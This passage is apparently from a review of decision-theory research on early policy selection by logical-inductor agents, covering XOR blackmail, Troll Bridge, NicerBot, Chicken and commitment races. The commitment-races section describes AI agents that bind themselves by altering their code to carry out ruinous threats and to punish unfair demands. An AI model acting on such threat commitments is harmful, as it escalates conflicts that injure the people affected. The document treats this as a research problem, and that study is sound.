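Diffractor's argument counts most strongly against paying when the fact is easy. If Omega asks what the agent would do if 1 were even, the supposition affects almost everything the agent believes, and no way of altering those beliefs seems more natural than another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes the supposition that an algorithm gives a different output as mathematically undefined. Diffractor accepts that policy selection can handle hard mixed-upside problems, though not in a principled way. In a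 separate example, Diffractor adds that the agent should first learn whatever Omega will leave unaltered.

An agent can also have a reason to pay without caring about impossible worlds. A commenter on Nesov's post noted that an agent that calculates "even" can't be sure it is the original. It might be the altered copy that Omega is running to make its prediction, in which case paying earns the original a real $1,000. Diffractor similarly concludes that the agent should think of itself as controlling the predictor's calculation, which takes place in the actual world.

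### XOR blackmail

In the mugging, an agent that updates on the digit refuses and an updateless agent pays. In XOR blackmail, the agent that updates is the one that pays. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter in exactly two cases:

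- The house has no termites and the homeowner will pay.
- The house has termites and the homeowner will not pay.

The letter explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true.) In *termite dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, since the sender did not put the termites there.

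An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays once it has the letter, because it expects to lose less by paying. If it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000. If it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. However, paying does nothing to remove termites.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. An agent that chooses its policy before any letter arrives faces these losses:

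| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter arrives | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter arrives | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Early policy selection therefore selects refusal. The extra $990 is the average cost of paying $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites. If the share of houses with termites is d, refusing saves 1,000(1 − d) dollars on average, so it is the better policy for any d below 1, whereas in the mugging the better policy changes at a certain probability. The predictor's accuracy doesn't matter either, since an agent that pays loses $1,000 each time a letter arrives and has termites just as often as one that refuses.

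Soares and Fallenstein gave an earlier version with much higher stakes. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. Refusing costs the program $0.6 million on average. Paying costs $100.2 million on average, because the program also pays the blackmailer in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal.

The policy calculation is also evidential, since the market at stage f(n) estimates the payoff conditional on the agent's policy. It gives the right answer because the agent hasn't received the letter yet. When the agent explores, it draws a policy at random, so its policy is independent of whether the house has termites, and the market comes to assign termites a probability of 1% under either policy. Once the letter arrives, the homeowner either pays and has no termites or refuses and has them. The agent's action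 then appears to be excellent evidence about the house, although the predictor created this correlation by choosing when to send the letter.

Agents that follow other decision theories refuse to pay even after the letter has arrived. A causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on the termites. Soares and Levinstein favour functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. The output affects whether the predictor sends the letter, but not whether the house has termites, so this agent also refuses. The philosopher David Lewis had already accused evidential decision theory of recommending that agents behave like an ostrich, avoiding bad news instead of bad events. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish this charge, and offer a new case that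 they think does.

### How the letter reaches the agent

The formal version is awkward to set up. For the agent to respond to the letter, the prices that its policy reads must reflect the letter. Demski has the predictor write the letter straight into the deductive process, the growing list of sentences behind P_n. But the predictor can't decide whether to send the letter until it knows how the agent would respond, and the agent responds only if the letter is on the list. Demski's solution uses a simulated copy of the agent:

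1. The predictor runs a copy whose list includes the letter, whether or not the real agent will receive one.
2. It observes whether the copy pays, and finds out whether the house has termites.
3. If exactly one of these is true, it adds the letter to the real agent's list.
4. The real agent computes P_n from its list and runs its policy on those prices.

The letter must enter the list after stage f(n). If it enters earlier, the market treats the letter as given when it ranks the policies. The agent then compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and selects paying. The predictor foresees this and sends the letter to every such agent whose house has no termites. As with the sensor readings in the flower-planting problem, a slower f does not reliably fix this, so the designer has to keep the letter out of the early stages.

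Demski notes that the set-up is especially tricky if the predictor knows the agent better than the agent knows itself. The copy always finds the letter on its list, even when the predictor is not going to send one. If the copy had enough time to work out the predictor's decision, it could prove that no letter was coming, and its list would then contradict itself. A logical inductor's guarantees assume a consistent list, so the copy's prices might become meaningless. The policy of refusing regardless of the prices would still produce a refusal, but a policy that depended on the prices could produce any action.

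## Troll Bridge: a problem that early selection does not solve

Early policy selection relies on exploration to correct the agent's beliefs about policies it would not otherwise choose, but exploration is dangerous in Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. If it crosses because its exploration rule is active, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski presents this as a problem the method gets wrong, and credits most of the ideas to Sam Eisenstat.

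The troll can tell when the agent is exploring by recomputing the prices of the selection stage, f(n).

### A belief that confirms itself

Suppose the agent has two policies, "always cross" and "always stay", and explores in 1% of problems by picking one of them with equal probability. If the early prices value crossing at less than 5, the agent selects staying and crosses only when exploring, in 0.5% of problems. The troll destroys the bridge each time it crosses, so all the evidence indicates that crossing yields nothing. The agent earns 4.975 on average.

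If the early prices put the value of crossing above 5, the agent crosses in 99.5% of problems, and the bridge nearly always holds. The average payoff from crossing is then about 9.95, which supports the optimistic belief just as well.

So far the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs, so a designer might try to fix the problem by giving most of the market's initial money to traders who favour crossing. That would be enough for an agent that learns only from rewards, which keeps crossing if it starts with a high enough opinion of the bridge, as Demski notes in a later post, *Troll Bridge* (2019). But a logical inductor also learns from proofs, and Demski argues that a proof eventually convinces even an initially optimistic agent not to cross.

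### Löb's theorem

The argument uses Löb's theorem (1955), which concerns statements of the form "if X has a proof, then X is true". Anyone who trusts a proof system believes this statement for every X. But the theorem implies that a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove the statement only when it can also prove X itself.

To see why, suppose the system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true". Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then X is true". (Logicians can construct such self-referential sentences by coding sentences as numbers.) The system can then reason as follows:

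1. If L has a proof, the system can check that proof, and so can prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of X.
2. So if L has a proof, X has a proof, and therefore X is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly what L asserts, so it amounts to a proof of L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, X is true.

For example, let X be "0 = 1". A system that proves "0 = 1 has no proof" also proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", and so proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

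If an agent that acts on proofs can prove that finding a proof of X would make it behave in a way that makes X true, then, oddly, it can prove X, even if it has no other reason to believe X.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that a real agent can find only finitely many proofs, so the theorem might not apply. Demski replied that Andrew Critch had proved a version for limited proof searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a form of it for a statement φ[k] about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k above some threshold, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then, for every large enough k, φ[k] has a proof of length at most k.

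### Why an optimistic agent stops crossing

Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0". Demski's 2017 sketch runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose the market has a proof of B by stage f(n).
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway.
3. Either the agent is exploring, or the market at stage f(n) values crossing at least as highly as staying.
4. If n is large enough, the market respects the proof. It values crossing at about 0 and staying at about 5.
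5. So the agent must be exploring. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets 0.

Steps 2 to 5 use the supposition in step 1 to derive B, the statement that if the agent crosses, it gets 0. Together, the steps prove "if B has a proof, then B is true". The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove B. Once it has proved B, the market values crossing at about 0, and the agent crosses only when it explores.

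The proof contains no false step, and B is true of this agent. When the agent isn't exploring, it stays, so the condition in B is false and B holds automatically. When it explores and crosses, it gets 0. But an agent that ignored the proof could cross and get 10.

According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses a logical inductor might cross for a long time, reliably earning 10, and then find the proof and stop. Demski states this result without proving it. Past success doesn't protect the agent, because traders can buy a proved statement without risk.

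The agent refuses to cross because of the proof, not because it weighs a small chance of disaster against a likely gain. If a destroyed bridge were worth 4.99 instead of 0, the same argument would apply, and the agent would give up a gain of 5 to avoid a loss of 0.01. Probabilities help with some other difficulties that Löb's theorem causes. Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that agents who reason probabilistically escape an obstacle to trusting their successors. Probabilities don't help in Troll Bridge, because the proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will be destroyed if it crosses.

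### Is the agent making a mistake?

Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has two actions, with no troll and no exploration. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10.

Suppose this agent has a proof that action 1 pays 0. If it takes action 1 anyway, it must also have a proof that action 1 pays 10, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. But Peano arithmetic also proves that it does, by checking the agent's program. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that action 1 pays 0 without the initial supposition.

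The example counts against the rule, from discussions of counterfactual mugging, that Omega should believe whichever "if" statement has the shorter proof. "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" has a fairly short proof, but it seems to misdescribe what action 1 would lead to. The agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by choosing an action.

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The commenter argued that an agent that crosses only after proving it is safe has in effect proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should expect the bridge to fall. Demski accepted that an agent that needs proof can't be blamed for not crossing, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent. But an agent that uses probabilities could accept a small risk, and this one instead becomes certain that crossing would lead to the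 worst outcome.

Demski compared the mistake to that of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only weak players put their queen in danger and that a weak player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail. Demski later conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after one that looks bad, if there is independent reason to think it bad. But the reasoning is circular when the move looks bad only because of the later mistakes that the player predicts from it. Demski thought the probabilistic agent at the bridge was reasoning this way.

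Removing exploration as a remedy brings back the five-and-ten problem. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes the dilemma. An agent that obeys any proof about what it will do can end up taking the $5. It can avoid this by defying such proofs, but it then gets Troll Bridge wrong if it works out an action's consequences by adding the action to what it already knows. Exploration is a milder form of that defiance, and the troll punishes crossings that result from either rule.

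### Why a slower f only delays the failure

With a logical coin, later problems can use more distant digits of pi, so if f grows slowly enough, the agent can select its policy for each problem before the market's prices reflect the relevant digit. In Troll Bridge, a single argument covers every sufficiently large n, and the agent would have to select its policy before prices reflect that argument. If f grows without limit, the selection stage eventually comes too late for this.

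Suppose the market finds the argument at stage 40. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent stops crossing at problem 2^40, about the trillionth. If f is the logarithm of the logarithm, it stops at a problem whose number has about 331 billion digits. The agent may earn 10 on each earlier problem, but in the limit it still refuses to cross.

A constant f could keep the proof from affecting policy selection. If f(n) is 20 for every n, the agent always uses the prices from stage 20, so the proof has no effect if the market hasn't found it by then. But later payoffs have no effect either, so they can't correct those prices. If the prices favour staying, or undervalue the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, the agent never learns otherwise. The guarantees of logical induction don't help because they hold only in the limit.

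There may be no good constant. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski points out that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop thinking very early, but its beliefs need time to become reasonable. Even if stage 20 were early enough, the agent might select the policy "take whichever action P_n rates higher", which relies on the late market, whose prices already reflect the proof.

A commenter there suggested that the agent could instead think freely, notice when a line of thought has harmed it, and return to its earlier beliefs. Demski replied with a case in which Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has at some point realised that Omega is doing this. An agent that realises this and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, and Omega punishes it anyway.

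### Christiano's doubt

In comments on the 2017 post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the argument. He thought the phrase "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care, and suggested a test case in which a trader with 90% of the market's initial money badly wants the agent to cross.

Such a trader threatens step 4, which assumes that the market respects a proof of B. If the trader could keep the value of crossing above 5 despite the proof, the agent would cross without exploring, the bridge would hold, and B would be false. The agent could then no longer show that a proof of B implies B, so Löb's theorem would give it no proof of B, and the trader would never have to bet against one.

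Demski replied that in a version of logical induction where a statement's price jumps to $1 as soon as it has a proof, the trader would immediately lose its money and step 4 would hold. Demski expected much the same for an inductor whose prices only move quickly towards $1, but acknowledged that this difference might block the argument and that someone should check.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (February 2018) considers this question with payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0. It concludes that the agent probably fails if prices jump to $1. The standard inductor appears able to fail too, because of how it limits traders' bets. The limit counts only losses in worlds consistent with the theorems proved so far. Buying a proved statement can't lose money in any of those worlds, so a trader can buy any amount of it. Even a trader with little money can wait for a proof of B and then place a bet large enough to overwhelm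 the rich trader. The market then assigns B a high probability, as step 4 requires.

The post adds that this loophole invalidates an earlier argument that different logical inductors can settle on different options in the five-and-ten problem. A rich trader that undervalues the $10 faces the same danger if a proof of the true payoff appears.

### Making the market slower to believe proofs

*Passing Troll Bridge* closes the loophole by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, based on the minimum its holdings could be worth. A trader with little money then can't place an enormous bet, even on a proved statement.

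The post adds an "enforcer", a trader that starts with a lot of money and uses it to keep the market's value for crossing from falling too low. It buys shares that pay $1 if crossing succeeds, with the bet void if the agent stays. It starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents, and is ready to spend its whole initial budget by 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, the market values crossing above 0.505, while the value of staying settles near 0.5, so the agent crosses.

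Traders who want to push the value lower must sell these shares to the enforcer for at most 51 cents each. If the agent explores in 1% of problems and crosses in half of those, a share on which the bet stands pays $1 about 99.5% of the time. The sellers lose about 48 cents per share on average, and the enforcer grows richer. A proof of B wouldn't necessarily change the market's price, so the Löbian argument fails and the proof need not appear.

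The argument requires the enforcer to start with enough money that its opponents almost certainly never catch up. The post does not prove that this is possible, but it is plausible because the opponents are playing a losing game against a much richer player. The argument also assumes that news of successful crossings reaches the market as readily as news of explosions. The modified market is not a logical inductor, since some efficient traders can exploit it by rapidly increasing their bets on settled statements, but the post says it keeps every property proved in *Logical Induction*. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky" and says a proper one would probably not need exploration.

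In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers solutions that let an agent reason logically "but with some looseness", but worries that the looseness has no justification apart from Troll Bridge. Letting traders profit fully from proofs makes the market more accurate but also makes the agent refuse to cross. Demski therefore wants a solution in which the agent becomes certain of whatever it has proved and still crosses.

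### Separating "if I cross" from "if I were to cross"

Demski proposes giving the agent two estimates for each action. The conditional expectation is what the agent would expect on learning that it takes the action. The counterfactual expectation is what it thinks the action would lead to, and it uses this estimate to choose. The agent should not calculate one from the other, but the two should agree in practice. Demski argues that an agent whose estimates differ will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money.

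Suppose both estimates for crossing start at 10 and the agent finds a proof of B. The conditional expectation falls to 0, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looks best, and the bridge would hold. A proof of B therefore no longer makes B true, so Löb's theorem doesn't yield a proof of B. The conditional expectation never has to fall, and the two estimates agree.

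Demski argues that refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake if the troll destroyed the bridge whenever the two estimates differ. Such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and those who do decide that way refuse to cross, so nobody could cross safely.

Demski had not constructed an agent of this kind. The main difficulty is getting it to learn counterfactual estimates that match its experience. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent might believe that taking both boxes would always have earned it a little more than taking one. When it takes one box, it never observes what taking both would have earned, so traders that bet on the correct estimate may be unable to profit.

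Applying the proposal to early policy selection would mean replacing the conditional expectation in the formula that ranks policies. It would not remove the need to choose early, because Demski's new agent is not updateless and doesn't handle counterfactual mugging. Demski treats counterfactuals and updatelessness as separate problems, and classes Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem as problems about counterfactuals. Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents that reason logically may have to remain vulnerable to it.

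## Two agents that both commit early

In nearly all the problems so far, the other party follows a fixed rule, and the agent only has to find the best policy against it. If the other party is also an agent that selects its policy early, each has to choose before knowing the other's choice.

### NicerBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player again gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If one player cooperates with probability a and the other independently cooperates with probability b, the first player's average payoff is

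1 − a + 2b.

Always cooperating therefore earns a player 1 less than always defecting, and is better only if it raises the other's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. A policy can have this effect by responding to the other player. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski describes NicerBot, a policy that takes the other player's probability of cooperating from P_n, adds a small margin, and cooperates with the resulting probability, using a self-referential sentence in place of a coin.

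Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. Against a player that always defects, NicerBot cooperates 5% of the time, and the defector gets 1.10. Against a player that cooperates 95% of the time, NicerBot always cooperates, and the other player gets 2.05. The other player therefore does better by cooperating with NicerBot.

When two NicerBots meet, the margin leads both to cooperate with 100% probability. Each has to cooperate more often than the other until it reaches 100%, so no lower pair of probabilities is consistent. Without the margin, each would copy the other, and any shared probability would be consistent, including zero.

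An agent could discover this policy by exploring. It occasionally picks NicerBot at random. The other player works out this choice by recomputing stage f(n), and then does best by cooperating. The agent learns that NicerBot leads to high utility and starts to select it. Demski therefore considered NicerBot a plausible outcome in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, but did not derive what two such agents would do.

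A pair of NicerBots is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by switching policies alone. Each gets 2, but a player that cut its cooperation to 95% would get 2.05 and leave its partner with 1.90. Demski thought the players might hover around NicerBot without settling on it.

A shrewder opponent could defect against NicerBot and cooperate only with policies that add a much larger margin, so that the agent learns to be more generous. If the margin rises to 40 points, the opponent cooperates 60% of the time and gets 2.40, while the agent gets 1.20. The agent still prefers this to the 1 it gets when both defect. To teach the agent this, the opponent has to give up some payoff in the early problems to gain more in later ones, which an agent that treats each problem alone wouldn't do.

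NicerBot also fails against an agent that chooses its action by the late prices and explores over single actions. That agent learns to defect, as Garrabrant expected of such agents, because NicerBot doesn't predict its exploration and so doesn't reward it for cooperating.

Demski expected the outcome to change dramatically if the two agents had different f. Suppose that in problem 1,500,000, agent A selects its policy at stage 4 and agent B at stage 20. B may be able to work out A's policy before selecting its own, and A could take advantage of this by selecting the policy "cooperate 51% of the time if B always cooperates, and otherwise defect". B then gets 1.02 for always cooperating and at most 1 for anything else, so it cooperates, and A gets 2.49. But A has to find this policy with the beliefs of stage 4. If those beliefs lead it to select "always cooperate" instead, B defects and gets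 3.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver's payoffs are:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 3 | −10 |
| Swerve | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other driver swerves, given that this driver has committed to going straight. Committing is worth 3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10. If the other driver would also swerve with probability q against a driver who swerves, then swerving is worth 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1. Committing is therefore better when q is above 11/12, or about 91.7%.

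An agent could reach that level of confidence through experience. Suppose 19 of every 20 drivers it has learned about were updateful, and swerved once they saw that the other driver would not. The early market then puts q at 95%, so going straight is worth 2.35 and swerving 1.95, and the agent commits. Another agent that has learned from the same kind of drivers also commits, and the two crash when they meet, even though each had a sound estimate for the drivers it had met before. If both select policies at stage 20, they crash in every problem in the batch except those where one explores.

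A driver might avoid this by selecting the policy of a responder, which swerves if the other driver has committed to going straight. When two responders meet, they use the parity of an agreed digit of pi to decide which of them goes straight, so each gets 2 on average. But a responder gets only 1 against a committed driver, who gets 3, and two committed drivers still get −10 each. These are the payoffs of the original game, with "commit" in place of "go straight" and "respond" in place of "swerve", so the two agents face the same problem when they choose between policies.

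More computing power can be a handicap. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* described an agent that searches for proofs and swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve. Another commenter replied that a human facing this agent should go straight, because the agent has enough computing power to simulate that decision and respond to it. The agent would find no proof that the human swerves, so it would swerve. The human wins by being easy to predict, like the player who wrote 9 in the number game.

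### The race to commit first

In response to Garrabrant's 2016 proposal for a small computing budget, Wei Dai pointed out that builders of such agents would have a reason to compete to make it smaller. A builder who gives the first stage less time gains in two ways. Its agent commits sooner, so other agents are more likely to treat that agent's policy as settled and adapt to it. The agent also has less chance to learn of the others' commitments and adapt to them. Each builder therefore wants to give the first stage less time than would otherwise be best. Dai wanted to avoid this arms race but didn't know how.

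With early policy selection, such a race can make the beliefs useless within a few moves. In problem 1,500,000, a builder who uses the base-2 logarithm for f selects at stage 20. A rival can apply the logarithm twice and select at stage 4, the first builder can respond by moving to stage 2, and the rival can then move to stage 1, when the market has hardly begun to compute. Both agents would have been better informed at stage 20, but neither builder gains by returning there alone if the other agent will exploit it.

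*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a race to commit among agents that judge options only by their expected consequences and ignore how those options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat, even one made only because it was expected to give in. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the other. "First" here means that one agent had already committed when the other learned about it, regardless of which committed earlier by the clock. The other may learn this by reasoning, without ever meeting the first.

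An agent with a fixed f can't choose to commit earlier, so only its builders can race to make it commit first. A UDT2 agent decides for itself when to stop thinking, so it could join the race directly.

In Kokotajlo's example, two well-meaning agents each think briefly about bargaining and commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands. One measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

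The two standards can clash. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of a resource, B can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first standard maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The second gives each the same fraction of the most they could hope for, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, their demands add up to 116.7. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and has promised to resist it.

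Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may commit before they are wise enough to see this danger and choose a more flexible commitment, because the advantage of being first competes with their motive to think longer. In reply to the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, Kokotajlo says that an artificial agent can bind itself by altering its code, whereas people find it hard to bind themselves for life, and that concern for reputation may restrain such agents less. In 2019 Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but by September 2020 ranked them among the most important things to think about.

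### Why choosing an equilibrium takes learning

Demski's 2019 post argues more generally that updateless agents lack what they need to coordinate. An updateless agent has an advantage over an updateful one because it can commit to going straight, or to ignoring drivers who do, and leave the other to adapt. Two updateless agents can't both have this advantage. Each wants to fix its policy before the other does, but also to know how the other will respond. Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

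Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an action, because there are far more policies than actions and the agent has less time to compare them.

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and a third in which each swerves with probability 11/12. Knowing that the other driver is rational doesn't tell an agent which of these to expect. In most accounts, players learn an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. The repetition may be real or imagined, as in fictitious play, where each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. An updateless agent cuts itself off from this information when it chooses its policy before looking at it.

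Demski tests the idea on one of the few working models of cooperation between programs. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate. If there were a proof that two FairBots both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, which was also why the agent did not cross the troll's bridge, such a proof exists, so the two programs cooperate.

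*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends this kind of cooperation to programs with limited time for proofs. Earlier schemes had each program check whether the other's code was identical to its own, so a trivial difference could prevent cooperation. Critch's programs cooperate based on what they can prove about each other's behaviour, so their code can be quite different.

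No learning seems to be involved, but Demski points out that one can calculate what FairBot does by treating it as a player in a repeated game. FairBot cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating until the other player defects, after which it never cooperates again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim Trigger. On this reading, even a program that works purely by logic responds to a history of play, though the history is imaginary. Demski offers this as an intuition and says it is far from a proof.

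Learning brings its own difficulty, because players in a repeated game can reward and punish each other, so almost any outcome can be stable if it gives each player more than that player could secure alone. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes possible, but so does the lopsided split of 2.40 and 1.20. Demski compares the new situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each will hunt a hare instead if they doubt the other will join.

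Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for their learning agents, which must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff than they expect to get. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though they care only about the current round, whereas players that use fictitious play always end up defecting. The theorem allows many other outcomes, but in the long run each player gets at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single action. In Chicken this is 1, which a driver can guarantee by swerving, so two of these agents can't keep crashing in every round.

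The same reasoning gives some hope for early policy selection. The policy "always swerve" is worth at least 1 whatever the other driver does, so once the early market has learned how low the payoff from a crash is, the agent shouldn't keep selecting a policy that leads to a crash every time. But with a logarithmic f, the results of crashes reach the selection stage extremely late, as payoffs do in the five-and-ten problem. The guarantee also gives no reason to expect the better outcomes rather than ones in which a driver gets barely more than 1.

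### Separate veils of ignorance

Updateless choice works well within a single agent because all its copies start from the same beliefs, as the two copies in the button problem do. Demski likens this to the veil of ignorance in moral philosophy, where people choose rules for society without knowing what position they will hold in it.

Two agents may each set aside what they have learned and choose a policy from a prior, but their priors may differ. Game theorists often assume that players share a prior and differ only in what they have observed since. Demski thinks this is roughly right for people because they have all learned from much the same world. Agents that set aside what they have learned lose that reason for having similar beliefs.

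For two agents with logical inductors, the difference could come from the market's starting weights. Suppose that in one market, most of the early money belongs to traders who expect the eastbound driver to go straight, and in the other, to traders who expect the westbound driver to. By stage 1,000,000 both markets may have learned which convention drivers use, but at stage 20 each may still assign high probability to the one it started with. If the eastbound driver uses the first market and the westbound driver uses the second, both then go straight. A slower-growing f makes this more likely because it leaves the markets less time to learn from the same facts.

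Demski concluded in 2019 that an agent should probably remain updateless about facts it observes, but that this doesn't seem to make sense for facts it computes. Demski was uncomfortable treating the two so differently, and suggested that agents might instead learn to be updateless where it helps. If they learned which possibilities to keep in mind, their veils of ignorance might match more closely, but it was unclear whether this would help them coordinate.

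One commenter doubted that any decision theory could do what Demski wanted, because no way of playing is best against all possible opponents. In Chicken, for example, going straight is the best move against a driver who swerves and the worst against one who doesn't. Demski agreed that no strategy is best against everyone, but wanted at least an account of what is rational to do given one's uncertainty about the other player. Decision theory gives such an account for a single agent, but the usual concept of equilibrium assumes the players somehow already know which equilibrium they are in.

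### Ways to coordinate

An agent that selects its policy early can still select one that waits and responds to the other player. In Chicken, an agent that waits avoids the crash but gives others a reason to commit against it.

A responder can discourage drivers from committing by sometimes refusing to swerve. Suppose it goes straight with probability r when it meets a committed driver. The committed driver then gets an average of 3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r, compared with 2 if it had been a responder too. Committing is worse than responding once r is above 1/13, or about 7.7%. At r = 8%, the committed driver averages 1.96 and the responder averages 0.12, whereas a responder that always swerves gets 1.

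This policy works well if the other agent foresees it and so never commits. It does not deter an agent that has already committed without considering it, and against such an agent the responder loses 0.88 on average for no benefit. The early market therefore has to estimate how many agents can still be influenced, which again requires knowledge of the other players.

Two agents could instead select a joint policy, which specifies what both of them do, by scoring every joint policy with the same rule. The rule has to be quite specific. Maximising the total payoff in Chicken excludes the crash but doesn't determine who swerves, because every other outcome adds up to 4. Maximising the product of the payoffs favours both drivers swerving (2 × 2 = 4) over only one going straight (3 × 1 = 3). Agents that use different rules may select incompatible parts of two joint policies, as in Kokotajlo's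 example, so they still have to coordinate on the rule.

The two agents might not need to agree on a norm explicitly if reasoning agents tend to arrive at similar ones. *Acausal normalcy* argues that agents which can't communicate should pay more attention to what is normal among such agents than to bargains with any particular one. If many agents expected the same norm, each would have a reason to follow it, and a slightly later f would give the early market time to discover it. But expecting norms to converge doesn't establish which norm agents will adopt, or that they will find it before they commit.

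More recent work has not eliminated the commitment race. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can easily resist another's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew that argument. The paper still makes the narrower claim that its proposed method can keep a slight overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster. A driver who refuses to look at the other is protected from intimidation, but if both drivers do this, they can still both commit to going straight.

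Other researchers try to make clashing commitments less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In Chicken, the drivers might arrange for crashes to be harmless, so that each gets 0 instead of −10. If both drivers still go straight in exactly the same situations as before, they are better off whenever they would have crashed and no worse off otherwise.

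However, making a crash less harmful also makes going straight more attractive. With a crash payoff of 0, the expected payoff is 3q for committing and still q + 1 for swerving, so committing is better once q exceeds 1/2, rather than 11/12. The drivers might then crash much more often. To keep the benefit, each driver must select its policy as if the crash payoff were still −10, and the other must be able to rely on this.

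Finding such an improvement can also be hard. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies, in three settings, how much computation it takes to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. It gives efficient algorithms for some cases and shows that others are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. An agent that selects its policy very early may not have time for the harder cases.

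The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely, and published a research agenda in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. Outside participants stressed that the basic concepts still needed clarifying.

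## How early to commit: what the cases require

Even an agent that faces no rival needs a suitable f. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", partly because it depends on a careful choice of f. The agent has to select its policy after its beliefs are sensible, but before the market's prices reflect facts that should not influence the selection. Those facts vary from problem to problem.

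| Problem | The agent must select its policy before | Does a slower f help? |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | No deadline | Not needed |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | The predictor's stage, with time left for the predictor to repeat the selection | Yes, if the predictor's stage rises with n |
| Counterfactual mugging | The market has nearly settled the digit | Yes, if later problems use more distant digits |
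| Planting flowers | The market learns whether the creator runs the agent | Yes, unless an early axiom or sensor reading implies that the agent exists |
| XOR blackmail | The letter enters the list of theorems | Only if the letter enters late |
| Troll Bridge | The market finds the proof that crossing fails | Only for a while |

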